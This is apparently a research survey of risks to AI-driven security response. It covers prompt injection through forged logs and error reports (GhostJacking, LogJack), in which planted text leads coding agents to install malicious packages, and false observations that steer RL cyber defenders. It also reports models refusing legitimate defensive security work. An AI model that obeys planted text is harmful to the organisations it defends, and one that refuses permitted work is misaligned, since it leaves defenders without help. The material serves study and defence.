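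This attack needs an agent with permission to read the firewall's log and change Cloudflare settings. Tenet found at least 48 organisations, including six Fortune 500 companies, with a setup that might be vulnerable. Tenet's other attacks use access tokens and addresses that companies had left in public web pages or code to send false error reports directly to Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect software errors. The reports lead the agent to install a malicious package. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog tokens and nearly 2,400 exposed Sentry addresses. These numbers count possible targets, and PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* notes that nobody has confirmed an attack of this kind on a production system.

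The Sentry attack also shows how one agent's wrong verdict can lead another agent to take a wrong action. Sentry's own agent, Seer, analyses errors. In Tenet's demonstration, Cursor queried Sentry about an error, and Seer read the planted text and returned the attacker's repair as its own finding. Cursor accepted the finding and ran the malicious package. A rule that tells an agent to distrust raw logs may not help here, because the text now arrives in a report from another agent that it trusts.

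Tenet's success rates are hard to reconcile with Shah's. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that the Cloudflare attack worked about 90 per cent of the time against Claude Code, a coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a setup that Cloudflare itself recommends. In LogJack, the same model never ran an attacker's command verbatim in 160 trials. Tech Jack Solutions reports an 85 per cent success rate for an earlier Tenet attack that used false Sentry errors against Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, but notes that nobody had independently reproduced the result.

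Tenet has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but the two tests also measured different things. Shah counted exact copies of the attacker's command, while Tenet presumably counted any change that achieved the attacker's aim. The agents and their tools also differed. I expect the choice of planted texts mattered most, though. Shah tested 32 texts fixed in advance, whereas Tenet searched for one that worked and, in one case, had an AI agent build an attack that another agent would accept.

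An attacker can keep trying until some text works, since each attempt takes only a few web requests, and can then reuse that text. In LogJack, Claude Opus 4.6 ran the attacker's command 8.8 per cent of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 20 attempts would have about an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating the same text is likely to do worse, because a model that has resisted it five times will probably resist it again. The attacker would have to vary the wording, and each failure leaves more suspicious entries in the log for someone to notice.

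## Can forged alerts steer a defence learned by trial and error?

A defence trained by reinforcement learning usually receives only a coded summary of which machines have raised which kinds of alert, so a sentence planted in a log has no effect on it. To influence it, an attacker has to trigger false alerts or suppress real ones.

### What the agent learns to minimise

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to protect a network of 37 virtual machines. Every 30 seconds, the agent can switch off a machine, isolate one from the other parts of the network, or wait. Each machine is rated from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The payroll server's ratings are 2, 5 and 5. At each step, the agent receives 7 penalty points, the sum of the first two ratings, while an attacker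 controls the server. It receives 5 points while the server is off and 2.5 while it is isolated. The agent learns to keep its total penalty low over a session.

The agent has no command to reverse either action. An office PC has the same ratings as the payroll server. If the agent switches off a healthy office PC at the start of a two-hour session, it loses about 1,200 points. In the easier of the study's two attack scenarios, an unopposed attacker does about 2,900 points of damage, so three such mistakes lose more points than the attack.

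### Changing the action without changing the policy

The agent never sees the true state of the network, only an observation o, which consists mostly of alerts. Its policy is a function π (the Greek letter pi) that gives the probability of each action a after that observation:

π(a | o; θ)

Here θ (the Greek letter theta) stands for the numbers that training has fixed.

In an invented example, an intruder controls a single server in 10 per cent of training steps. An alert fires in 90 per cent of the steps with an intruder and 1 per cent of those without. After an alert, the chance of an intruder is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), or 91 per cent. Without one, it is about 1 per cent. The agent loses 7 points for each step with an intruder. Isolating the server prevents that loss but deducts 2.5 points, so it gives a better expected score when the chance of an intruder exceeds 2.5/7, or 36 per cent.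 The agent therefore learns to isolate the server after an alert and to wait otherwise.

An attacker who triggers the alert on a healthy server causes the agent to isolate it, for a penalty of 2.5 points per step. If the attacker instead suppresses the alert on a compromised server, the agent keeps waiting, and the penalty is 7 points per step. In both cases the attacker has replaced the true observation o with a false one, ô, so the agent draws its action from π(a | ô; θ). The policy's parameters θ haven't changed, so an engineer who compares the stored policy with a safe copy will find no difference.

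Poisoning during training does change θ, much as a poisoned baseline changes what a detector counts as normal. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) considers several ways to poison a network defender's training, including tampering with about 5 per cent of the rewards. In preliminary tests, the most effective was to alter the observed state of machines so that the agent became less likely to take the best action. The damage lasts until somebody retrains the agent, whereas false observations steer a finished policy only while the attacker keeps supplying them. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) describe a hidden trigger that an attacker inserts after training, without access to the training data. They tested it on six Atari games, not on network defence.

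### What the attacker must already control

In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021), Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues consider it unrealistic that an attacker would edit the agent's observations directly, because cryptography can protect logs and databases. They worry more about an attacker who does ordinary-looking things on machines they already control and lets the monitoring software record them accurately. Cryptography doesn't help here, because a signature on a log entry proves that nobody has altered the entry, not that the activity was honest.

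Such an attacker must work out which false observation would best steer the agent, and then which actions would produce it. For the second step, Molina-Markham and colleagues propose a probabilistic program, a model of the network that software can also run backwards to infer the likely causes of a desired observation.

The experiment used a simulated network of ten machines. The defender could isolate a machine or move it into a decoy network. The best version of the defender learned to let an ordinary data thief steal fake files from the decoy. When the thief mixed in normal-looking activity, it usually got the real files, and the defender never learned a suitable policy. The deception took place while the defender was still learning, so the result is evidence about poisoning and doesn't show how a finished policy would cope.

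The thief in this experiment also had a lot of access. It could replace any program on a machine it had compromised, although it couldn't touch the network's controller. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an attacker who has compromised some machines and can drop, delay, replay or inject part of the telemetry. Burbano, in *WIP*, goes further and analyses an attacker who has compromised part of the defence agent itself. The aim is to find out how far that attacker can steer the defences, and so which components most need hardening. The paper is a work in progress, and its abstract gives no results.

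These assumptions limit how far the work applies to outsiders. Someone who can reach only a public login page can cause failed-login alerts, but can't suppress an alert from an internal server or imitate an administrator's routine work. The assumptions are still plausible, because the agent exists to deal with intruders who already control one or two machines. The practical risk is that such an intruder could use the defence to disable machines they can't reach themselves.

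An operator could first find out which alerts matter most to the policy. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2025) presents a method for ranking each part of the observation, and each moment, by how much harm an attack on it does. The method was tested on a purpose-built strategy game, so an operator would have to produce a new ranking for a real network using that network.

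### Attackers who learn from the defence

An attacker can also present the agent with unfamiliar observations without forging anything, by behaving in a new way. Meijer (2024) notes in *The Art of Digital Deception* that researchers usually train these agents against predictable attackers. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) instead used an attacker that adapts. They attacked five trained defenders, four in CAGE 4 (a later network from the CAGE competitions) and one in another simulator, CyberWheel.

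In Trident, a small language model reads a summary of earlier attacks and proposes a strategy. A second model turns the strategy into a Python program that carries out the whole attack. Reinforcement learning trains the first model on scores taken from the simulator's logs. The researchers barred the programs from reading hidden facts, such as which machines are decoys.

The table gives each defender's average score, where lower is worse. The middle column shows scores against an attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no language model.

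| Defender | Scripted attacker | Attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN (CAGE 4) | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL 3 (CAGE 4) | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| H-MARL 4 (CAGE 4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| MARL (CAGE 4) | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| PPO (CyberWheel) | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

In CAGE 4, the defenders lost on average about seven times as much against Trident as against the scripted attacker (an increase of 628 per cent). The CyberWheel defender lost more than 99 per cent of its score. This doesn't mean that 99 per cent of the servers were compromised, because the score measures the defender's success with decoys, and the trained attacker had learned to give up on a machine after repeated failures. The ordinary learned attacker did slightly better than Trident in CyberWheel, which suggests that the scripted attacker was a very easy opponent.

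Most of the effect in CAGE 4 came from training the attacker. The same language model without training raised losses by 183 per cent. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defender, which stayed fixed throughout. To train this way, a real attacker would need a copy of the defence or a great many attempts that nobody acted on. Trident didn't test forged alerts, but it is good evidence that a defence's high score against a scripted attacker is a poor guide to how it will perform against an adaptive one.

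### A learned defence among false alerts

Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents in a simulator but tested them on a cyber range, a network of virtual machines running real operating systems. An automated attack program called Lore had two hours to attack it in each of 134 sessions. Lore focused on the quickest route to the payroll server in its "Guided" setting and moved more widely through the network in its "Exploratory" setting. In some sessions, simulated staff sent email, opened files and used internal websites.

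The researchers compared two learned agents with a hand-written rule that responds to every recognised sign of attack, and with doing nothing. One of the agents had trained with a 1 per cent rate of false and missing alerts. Five people experienced in log analysis also tried the task. The table gives average costs with staff present, so lower is better.

| Defender | Exploratory: attack damage | Exploratory: disruption | Exploratory: total | Guided: attack damage | Guided: disruption | Guided: total |
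|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Learned agent | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Learned agent, trained with false alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

The agent trained with false alerts beat the hand-written rule both with and without staff. The agent trained without them lost to the rule every time. During its training in the simulator, an alert always meant that the attacker had done something, so it had learned to trust every alert.

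Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing led to a lower total penalty than using any of the automated defenders. Based on the table's figures, attack damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much before the better of the two learned agents was worth running. People did far better than the software, mainly because they ignored false alerts, but only three people faced this attacker and two faced the other.

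The simulated staff are a rough stand-in for a forger. Their ordinary work raised the chance of a false alert for each kind of attack sign from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent in each 30-second step. Against the Guided attacker, this increased the total penalty by about 80 per cent for the better of the two learned agents and 109 per cent, or about 6,900 points, for the worse one. Those 6,900 points are more than twice the damage Lore did when nobody defended the network.

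Attack damage also rose for that agent, from 816 points to 1,435. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that Lore had more time to work while the agent handled false alerts. The agent can take only one action per step, so forged alerts could both cause unnecessary shutdowns and delay its response to a real intrusion.

Lore may even have produced such alerts unintentionally. Because of a setup mistake, the machine it started from ran no monitoring software, and the defenders could neither see nor disable it. From there, Lore scanned office PCs that it couldn't capture. The scans raised alerts, and the defenders could do little except cut off the PCs. An attacker with a single foothold and no access to the logs could deliberately use the same method to cause false positives on machines they can't capture. The study didn't measure how much of the harm came from these scans, and none of its attackers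 caused alerts on purpose.

### How a reward makes an agent over-respond

Even an agent that has learned to doubt its alerts will respond too often if its reward makes responding too cheap. The CAGE 2 competition provides a common example, which Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, write out in full:

reward per step = −0.1(h − 1) − v − b − 10i

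The attacker controls h ordinary machines and v servers. In a given step, b is 1 if the defender restores any machine to its original state, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupts a machine.

Restoring a server therefore loses the agent one point once, while leaving it compromised loses one point in every step. Suppose 100 steps remain and the agent must decide now, without gathering more evidence. If p is the probability that the server is compromised, restoring it saves 100p points on average and loses 1, so restoring is the better choice whenever p exceeds 1 per cent. An attacker who can raise the agent's estimate of p from almost zero to 2 per cent gets the server restored. The formula also deducts the same number of points for an idle server as for one with 10,000 customers connected.

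A larger penalty for restoring would raise this threshold, but someone still has to decide how many compromised machines one interruption is worth. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tested whether simpler rewards avoid the problem. It compared dense rewards, which add up many penalties at every step, with sparse rewards, which depend on only a few outcomes. The main tests used simulated networks of 2 to 50 machines.

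The most effective reward gave +1 for a step in which no machine was compromised, −1 for a step in which all were, and 0 otherwise. Agents trained with it lost fewer machines to the attacker on average than agents trained with the usual mixture of penalties. Sparse rewards could also produce agents that sparingly used actions with significant downsides, even though the reward didn't penalise them. But a reward that gave only the −1 did worst, presumably because the agent seldom received any signal to learn from.

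Bates and colleagues also found that standard scores can miss brief compromises. If an attacker holding two machines takes a third and the defender restores it within the same step, the usual score counts two compromised machines, while their own measure counts three. A defender that constantly loses and restores machines can therefore score the same on the usual measure as one that keeps the attacker out. They didn't test forged alerts, so it remains unclear whether an agent that acts sparingly would also be harder to provoke with them.

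Mujtaba and colleagues leave the trained policy alone and adjust its choices during an incident. They mix its action probabilities with those of a second policy that scores each action by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability:

final policy = (1 − α) × trained policy + α × second policy

If the trained policy has an 80 per cent chance of restoring a server and the second policy, which favours availability, has a 10 per cent chance, then weighting them equally (α = 0.5) gives the agent a 45 per cent chance of restoring it. An adaptive version switches between the two policies according to what the agent observes. The method worked in simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines, but building the same priorities into the training reward failed in the larger networks.

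This lets operators make an agent act less drastically without retraining it, but it doesn't defend against forged alerts. Both policies read the same observation, so a false alert can mislead both, and in the adaptive version it might also affect which policy is in control. The choice of score can also cause problems. Under the one Mujtaba and colleagues use, restoring a compromised server raises the agent's score, while a server the attacker never affected adds nothing.

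### From a simulated network to a cloud

*BlueSTAR* (2026) reports that the common simulators leave out dependencies between parts of an operating system, commands that fail, and the noise of real network protocols. Nyberg and colleagues ran into several of these problems on the range. Their agents treated every command as successful, but some commands never ran because the monitoring software's queues were full. In an early version, disconnecting a machine also cut off its alerts, so the agent couldn't see what happened there next. The simulated staff could also turn machines back on at first, which undid the agent's shutdowns.

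McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, similarly warn that moving these methods out of laboratory simulations can introduce many problems, which attackers often make worse. A cloud differs even more from the simulators than the range does. The networks in these experiments had between 2 and 61 machines, while a large cloud customer may run thousands, many of which exist for only minutes. Nyberg's agents at least need no retraining when machines appear or disappear, and removing a few machines at random made no significant difference to their results. But an intruder in a cloud may never need to capture a machine, because a stolen key to the management interface can be enough to copy data or change permissions. None of these experiments modelled that kind of attack.

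*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) states that such agents were still not in practical use, as Lohn and colleagues had found a year earlier. In September 2026, Nyberg and colleagues judged their own approach far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it was sensitive to false alerts. None of the studies here describes a learned policy in production.

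## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking the response system?

Cloud companies publish detailed reports after large outages, so there is a long public record of simpler automation in production, but there is none for learned policies. In the outages below, nobody attacked the software that made the harmful change, and most involved no machine learning. They still matter for AI-driven policies, which would use the same permissions and distribution systems and depend on the same services, but they can't show how often a model would choose the wrong action.

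### One wrong signal, many accounts

On Saturday 19 April 2025, Entra flagged some users' passwords as leaked at many organisations and locked those users out. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) includes one administrator's log entries. At 05:00:42 UTC, a Microsoft process added an application called MACE Credential Revocation to the organisation's Entra directory. At 05:01, the application cancelled the administrator's refresh tokens, the stored credentials that keep people signed in. Entra then blocked the administrator's account as a risk. Microsoft's service health page showed no problem, and resetting the password cleared the block.

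Early press reports blamed the new application. Vumetric's *Widespread Microsoft Entra lockouts tied to new security feature rollout* (2025) summarises a report from the same day that attributed the lockouts to false positives in the application's rollout. Microsoft's support staff, however, told customers that on 18 April the company had noticed some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs, which should have held only metadata about them. Microsoft cancelled those tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. Microsoft had publicly confirmed the token explanation by 21 April, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* (2025). Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) gives both explanations.

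The two are compatible, since the application may have been the tool that cancelled the tokens. But Microsoft dated the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, a day after the lockout in the log. The hours match, so the date may be a mistake.

Microsoft said a small percentage of users were affected but gave no total. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) quotes an administrator who had about half a dozen accounts blocked after their risk jumped from zero to high with no suspicious sign-ins.

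A clean-up procedure produced false alerts, and the organisations' sign-in rules then worked as their administrators had intended. Nothing in Microsoft's explanation suggests that a model assessed any user's risk incorrectly. A better risk model would have helped only if it could have detected signs that the alerts were false, such as the same alert appearing for many unrelated users within minutes.

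Mistakes also do more harm when they happen together, even if the average rate is the same. Suppose a company has ten wrong lockouts a year, and each takes the help desk ten minutes to fix. If they are spread over the year, hardly anyone notices them. If 100 happen on one morning every ten years, the help desk has about 17 hours of work at once. The system's long-run precision is the same in both cases.

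A case from 2 February 2026 is closer to an adaptive security policy. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a periodic workflow that turns off anonymous access to Microsoft's own storage accounts unless an account needs it. A data synchronisation problem caused the workflow to also turn off access to accounts that did need it, because virtual machines download setup software from them. From 18:03 UTC, customers in several regions had trouble creating virtual machines, and automated jobs on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, queued until they timed out.

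The workflow began region by region, but a defect in its health assessment let the error spread quickly to many regions. Monitoring detected failures after 26 minutes. Engineers didn't identify and disable the workflow until 21:18, more than three hours after it had started, and they reopened the last of the storage accounts at 00:30.

Microsoft mentions no machine learning here. The policy was sensible for most accounts but harmful for a few exceptions, and the software no longer had a correct list of them. An AI agent told to close public storage would need the same list. If the list was wrong, the agent could close storage that should stay public, even if its reasoning was sound.

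### Bad data sent everywhere at once

The best-known failure without an attacker is CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024. The company sent a faulty file of detection settings to its security software on customers' Windows machines, and the software crashed Windows when it read the file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Staff had to repair many of them by hand because they crashed again on every restart.

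Google Cloud had a similar failure on 12 June 2025, which disrupted the web checkout of one customer, Ventrata. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report, and Willison (2025) quotes the same account. A Google program called Service Control checks that each request to Google's cloud interfaces is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check and released the code one region at a time. No region had trouble, because the faulty part of the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change that nobody had made yet.

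At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, such a change went into the policy database with some fields left blank. The database copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed on the blank fields in every region, restarted, and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the new check everywhere within 40 minutes. One of the largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because all the restarting copies of Service Control read from the same database at once and overloaded it.

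This outage involved only automation. It shows that releasing code gradually gives little protection if the data that activates the code goes everywhere at once. This is a particular problem for adaptive policies, where rules and baselines change far more often than the code that reads them. Google now plans to let requests through when a check like this one fails. That seems reasonable for quotas, but if an authorisation check did the same, attackers would have a reason to crash it.

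Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 involved a machine learning model. Cloudflare carries traffic for its customers' websites and uses the model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request used to calculate the score. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the scores can keep up with new kinds of bot.

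Cloudflare (2025) explains that at 11:05 UTC its engineers changed some database permissions, after which the query returned duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that reads it had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, so the duplication was presumably worse than that.)

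The newer version of Cloudflare's software returned error pages to visitors. The older version did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. The second failure is more worrying for adaptive policies because the scoring system had no valid input but still produced a number, and the blocking rules used it like any other score.

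The fault was also hard to recognise. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each rebuild could produce a good file or a bad one, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, happened to fail at the same time. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but the team didn't focus on restoring an old version of the file until 13:37. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare described the outage as its worst since 2019.

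A wrong prediction by the model didn't cause the failure, and any program that read an oversized file could have failed in the same way. But machine learning created the need for constant updates, and at one file every five minutes, or 288 a day, nobody could have reviewed each one.

### Controllers that work against each other

Two automatic systems can each follow their own rules correctly and still cause an outage together. AWS keeps the network addresses of DynamoDB, its database service, up to date with a "planner", which writes new lists of addresses, and three independent "enactors", which put the latest list into the DNS. Having three means that updates continue if one fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of them collided in Northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025:

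1. One enactor checked that its list was newer than the list in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the planner wrote many newer lists, and a faster enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced that list with its own old one.
4. The faster enactor then cleaned up by deleting very old lists, including the one that was now in use.

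This removed every address for the region's main DynamoDB entry point. New connections to it failed from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers restored the addresses themselves by 2:25 a.m.

Later that morning, another automatic response made things worse. Load balancers spread traffic across servers, and AWS's health checks remove any server that seems to be failing. New servers were coming into use before their network settings had arrived, so healthy servers failed the check, left service, and came back when they passed the next one. This switching overloaded the health-check system and triggered an automatic failover, which removed more working capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the failover, and the connection errors on the affected load balancers stopped.

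Removing servers can overload those that remain. If ten servers each run at 80 per cent of capacity and a health check removes two, the remaining eight run at 100 per cent. Removing one more overloads the other seven, which may then fail their own checks.

A later entry in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a similar incident on 29 September 2026. A surge of requests used up the network connections of a service that supports Azure OpenAI, through which customers use OpenAI's models. Servers that couldn't reach their database failed a health check and restarted automatically, although the database was fine. The restarts left fewer servers to handle the load, while other programs kept retrying failed requests. The disruption affected one Swedish region for almost six hours. Adding servers and memory didn't end it, but changing the health check stopped the restarts.

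Recovery can also start this kind of loop. When Microsoft reopened its storage accounts after the February mistake, a backlog of jobs resumed at once and overloaded the service that gives programs their identities in the eastern United States. Automatic routing sent the repeated requests to the western region and overloaded that too. Engineers cleared the second problem at 06:05, almost six hours after it began.

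None of these loops involved machine learning or security decisions, but a similar loop could occur in a security system. Suppose an adaptive policy closes a network port after suspicious traffic, and a deployment tool that restores the approved configuration every 15 minutes reopens it. An engineer can find a loop between two fixed rules because it repeats exactly. If a response agent replaces one of the rules, its actions may vary from one round to the next, which could make the loop harder to find. The agent might also mistake the reopened port for an intruder's work and suspend the deployment tool's account.

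### Responders without their tools

Outages last longer when they also disable the tools for ending them. Cloudflare's customers manage their settings through a web dashboard, and its login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots. Turnstile failed in the same outage, so for about two and a half hours in total, most customers who weren't already signed in couldn't reach the dashboard to switch off the rules that were blocking their visitors.

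During the DynamoDB failure, AWS customers couldn't open or read support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and it was supposed to bypass the account information system if that system stopped responding. But the system kept responding with invalid information, so the site blocked legitimate users. Planning for a component that stops responding is much easier than planning for one that gives wrong answers, as language models are well known to do.

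Google posted its first notice about an hour after the June 2025 crashes began, because its status page had also failed. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring either, because it ran on Google Cloud.

Security controls can become unavailable in the same way. On 30 September 2026, a temporary pause on updates to Azure's network gateways expired, and a large number of updates resumed at once. Microsoft reports that attempts to manage several services, including Azure Firewall, failed intermittently for nearly six hours. An automated response that tried to add a firewall rule during that time might also have failed.

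A response agent also depends on a working language model, which a playbook running on the operator's own machines does not need. An agent that used Azure OpenAI in the Swedish region could have lost access to its model for much of 29 September. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter shared by all its Gemini models caused errors for almost two hours.

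A model that is running normally can also refuse a defender's request. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its responders first sent the attack logs to commercial models, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team instead used GLM 5.2, which Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes as a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face doesn't name the commercial models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

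Hugging Face was under attack, but the attacker didn't cause the refusals. The responders found another model and, by their own account, finished in hours what would usually take days. A company that had prepared no alternative would have lost more time, and an automated agent might not have detected that it needed one.

### An agent that does nothing

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) measured how often three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, refused legitimate security work. It analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every refusal was a mistake, because every request came from a defender in an approved competition.

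The models refused 12.2 per cent of requests overall. Claude refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 6.6 per cent. Together, they refused 43.8 per cent of requests for system hardening (changing settings to make a machine harder to attack), 34.3 per cent for analysing malicious software, 22.7 per cent for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9 per cent for responding to incidents. They refused no requests to analyse logs.

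Requests were refused more often when they contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and, more surprisingly, when students explained that they were defenders or had permission. The last column of the table is estimated from the published percentages.

| What the request contained | Refused with it | Refused without it | Conversations with it (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-related words | 30.5% | 11.2% | 120 |
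| A statement of permission or a defensive role | 21.8% | 11.6% | 135 |
| Such a statement, among requests with attack-related words | 50.0% | 28.7% | 10 |

The 50 per cent figure therefore seems to come from about ten conversations, too few to mean much. The other two comparisons are more reliable, but requests with attack-related words may also have asked for riskier things. When the researchers removed the statements of permission and tried again, refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. This is better evidence that the wording itself matters, because the tasks stayed the same.

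"Refusal" is also a broad category here. It includes advice to consult a professional and vague answers without usable detail. Campbell and colleagues identified these by matching typical phrases. The models are two years old, and current ones may refuse more or less often. Hugging Face still encountered the problem in July 2026, but one incident doesn't show how often it occurs.

When a model refuses a request, a person can reword it, try another model or do the work by hand. An agent could also try a different wording, but the model that refused would usually have to write it. The agent is usually part of a larger program that needs the model to return a command or a finding. If the model returns an apology instead, the program may run nothing, go on to the next step and eventually mark the incident as resolved. Developers often describe an agent's defensive role in its instructions, and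 in this study such statements were associated with more refusals.

The chance of a refusal also grows with each step in a task. Suppose an agent must analyse a malicious program and then harden the machine it infected. If refusals were independent and occurred at the study's rates, the agent would get through both steps only 37 per cent of the time (0.657 × 0.562). This figure is only an illustration, because Campbell and colleagues warn that agents may fail silently but didn't test any agents. Developers can reduce the danger by checking the output for refusals and passing refused tasks to another model or a person.

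Ordinary automation has also failed by doing nothing. On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut the only power line in use at one of Google's data centres in the United Kingdom. A controller should have started the generators, but it treated the supply as healthy because its sensors detected voltage on a second line. That line was live only up to a switch that staff had opened for repairs. The standby controller ran the same logic with the same sensors. The false reading also blocked staff from transferring the load remotely. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the disruption lasted just over six hours, according to Google Cloud.

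The controller used fixed logic, not machine learning, but the standby's failure is still a warning against using two copies of one model as a safeguard. A second agent that reads the same logs may well refuse the same request.

### An agent that doesn't stop

Agents can also do too much when nobody is attacking them. Some models ran dangerous commands when given LogJack's harmless logs. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises a Mandiant case in which a company's accounting agent got stuck in a loop. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions.

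The summary doesn't name the company or explain what started the loop, and the agent had no security role, but this is the only one of these cases in which an AI agent's own actions did the damage. The agent made at least four calls a second, at a little over three dollars each, and no single call would have looked alarming. A spending limit of 1,000 dollars would have stopped the accounting agent in little more than a minute. A response agent stuck in a similar loop might reset the same passwords or replace the same servers thousands of times.

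## Which technical limits reduce the damage of a wrong response?

Technical limits can reduce the damage of a wrong decision whether an attacker, a software fault or a model error caused it. For example, a spending limit would have stopped the accounting agent even if no one knew why it was looping. An operator can limit what the software reads, how it reaches a decision, and what it can change. Most published tests of these limits used ordinary faults, so there is much less evidence on how well they work against someone trying to get around them.

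### Removing what outsiders wrote

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built against their own attack, works on the first of these. Programs usually write log entries from fixed patterns with slots for the parts that vary, and an operator can find out in advance which slots outsiders are able to fill. AIOpsShield does this before the agent goes into use:

1. A crawler lists the pages and interfaces that the application offers to the public. The operator can add any it missed.
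2. A fuzzer sends requests to all of them, with a unique marker string in the parts an outsider could fill in.
3. The software collects every log, metric and trace and searches them for the marker, including versions with different capitals or in base64, a common encoding.
4. A language model writes a template that matches each kind of marked entry and labels its parts. So that the template doesn't fit only the marker, the model has to match five copies of the entry with different random strings in the marker's place. If the template fails, the model gets an error message and tries again.

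Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks the telemetry before the agent reads it. When an entry matches a template, AIOpsShield replaces the parts an outsider could have written with neutral labels. In one example, an attacker plants text in the username and referring page of a failed login, and the agent sees only "User#12" and "Referrer_url#16". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 500 errors. The original entries stay in the log for human investigators.

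The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel-booking system and 132 for the online shop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. Pandey and Bhujang found that sanitising log text lowered the average success rate of their attacks only from 26.6 to 13.2 per cent, though they used a different model and different tasks.

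The repeat test was easier for the defence than a real attack would be. AIOpsShield finds entry points with the same crawler and fuzzer that the attack uses, so it had already searched where the attack would look. Text that arrives another way, perhaps through an error message that appears only under heavy load, would reach the agent unchanged. Pasquini and colleagues think a thorough setup makes this unlikely, because the defender can read the application's source code and the attacker usually can't. They also recommend checking the templates by hand. The defender's advantage shrinks with every release that adds a field or rewords a message, unless the operator repeats the setup.

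In a cloud, the setup also has to cover the names of stored files. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists these names among the values that outsiders can write into logs.

AIOpsShield had little effect on the agent's ordinary work. Without an attack, a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 completed 18 of 36 runs on unfiltered telemetry and 17 of 36 with AIOpsShield, a difference that could easily be chance. But the 12 tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a misconfigured port and an unregistered database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. If an apostrophe in a surname crashed the booking page, the agent would have a harder time diagnosing the fault because it would see "User#12" in place of the surname.

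An agent that investigates attacks would lose more, because the attacker's text is often the evidence. It can't recognise a malicious database request if it sees only a label. AIOpsShield is therefore better suited to agents that repair faults than to agents that judge whether an attack took place.

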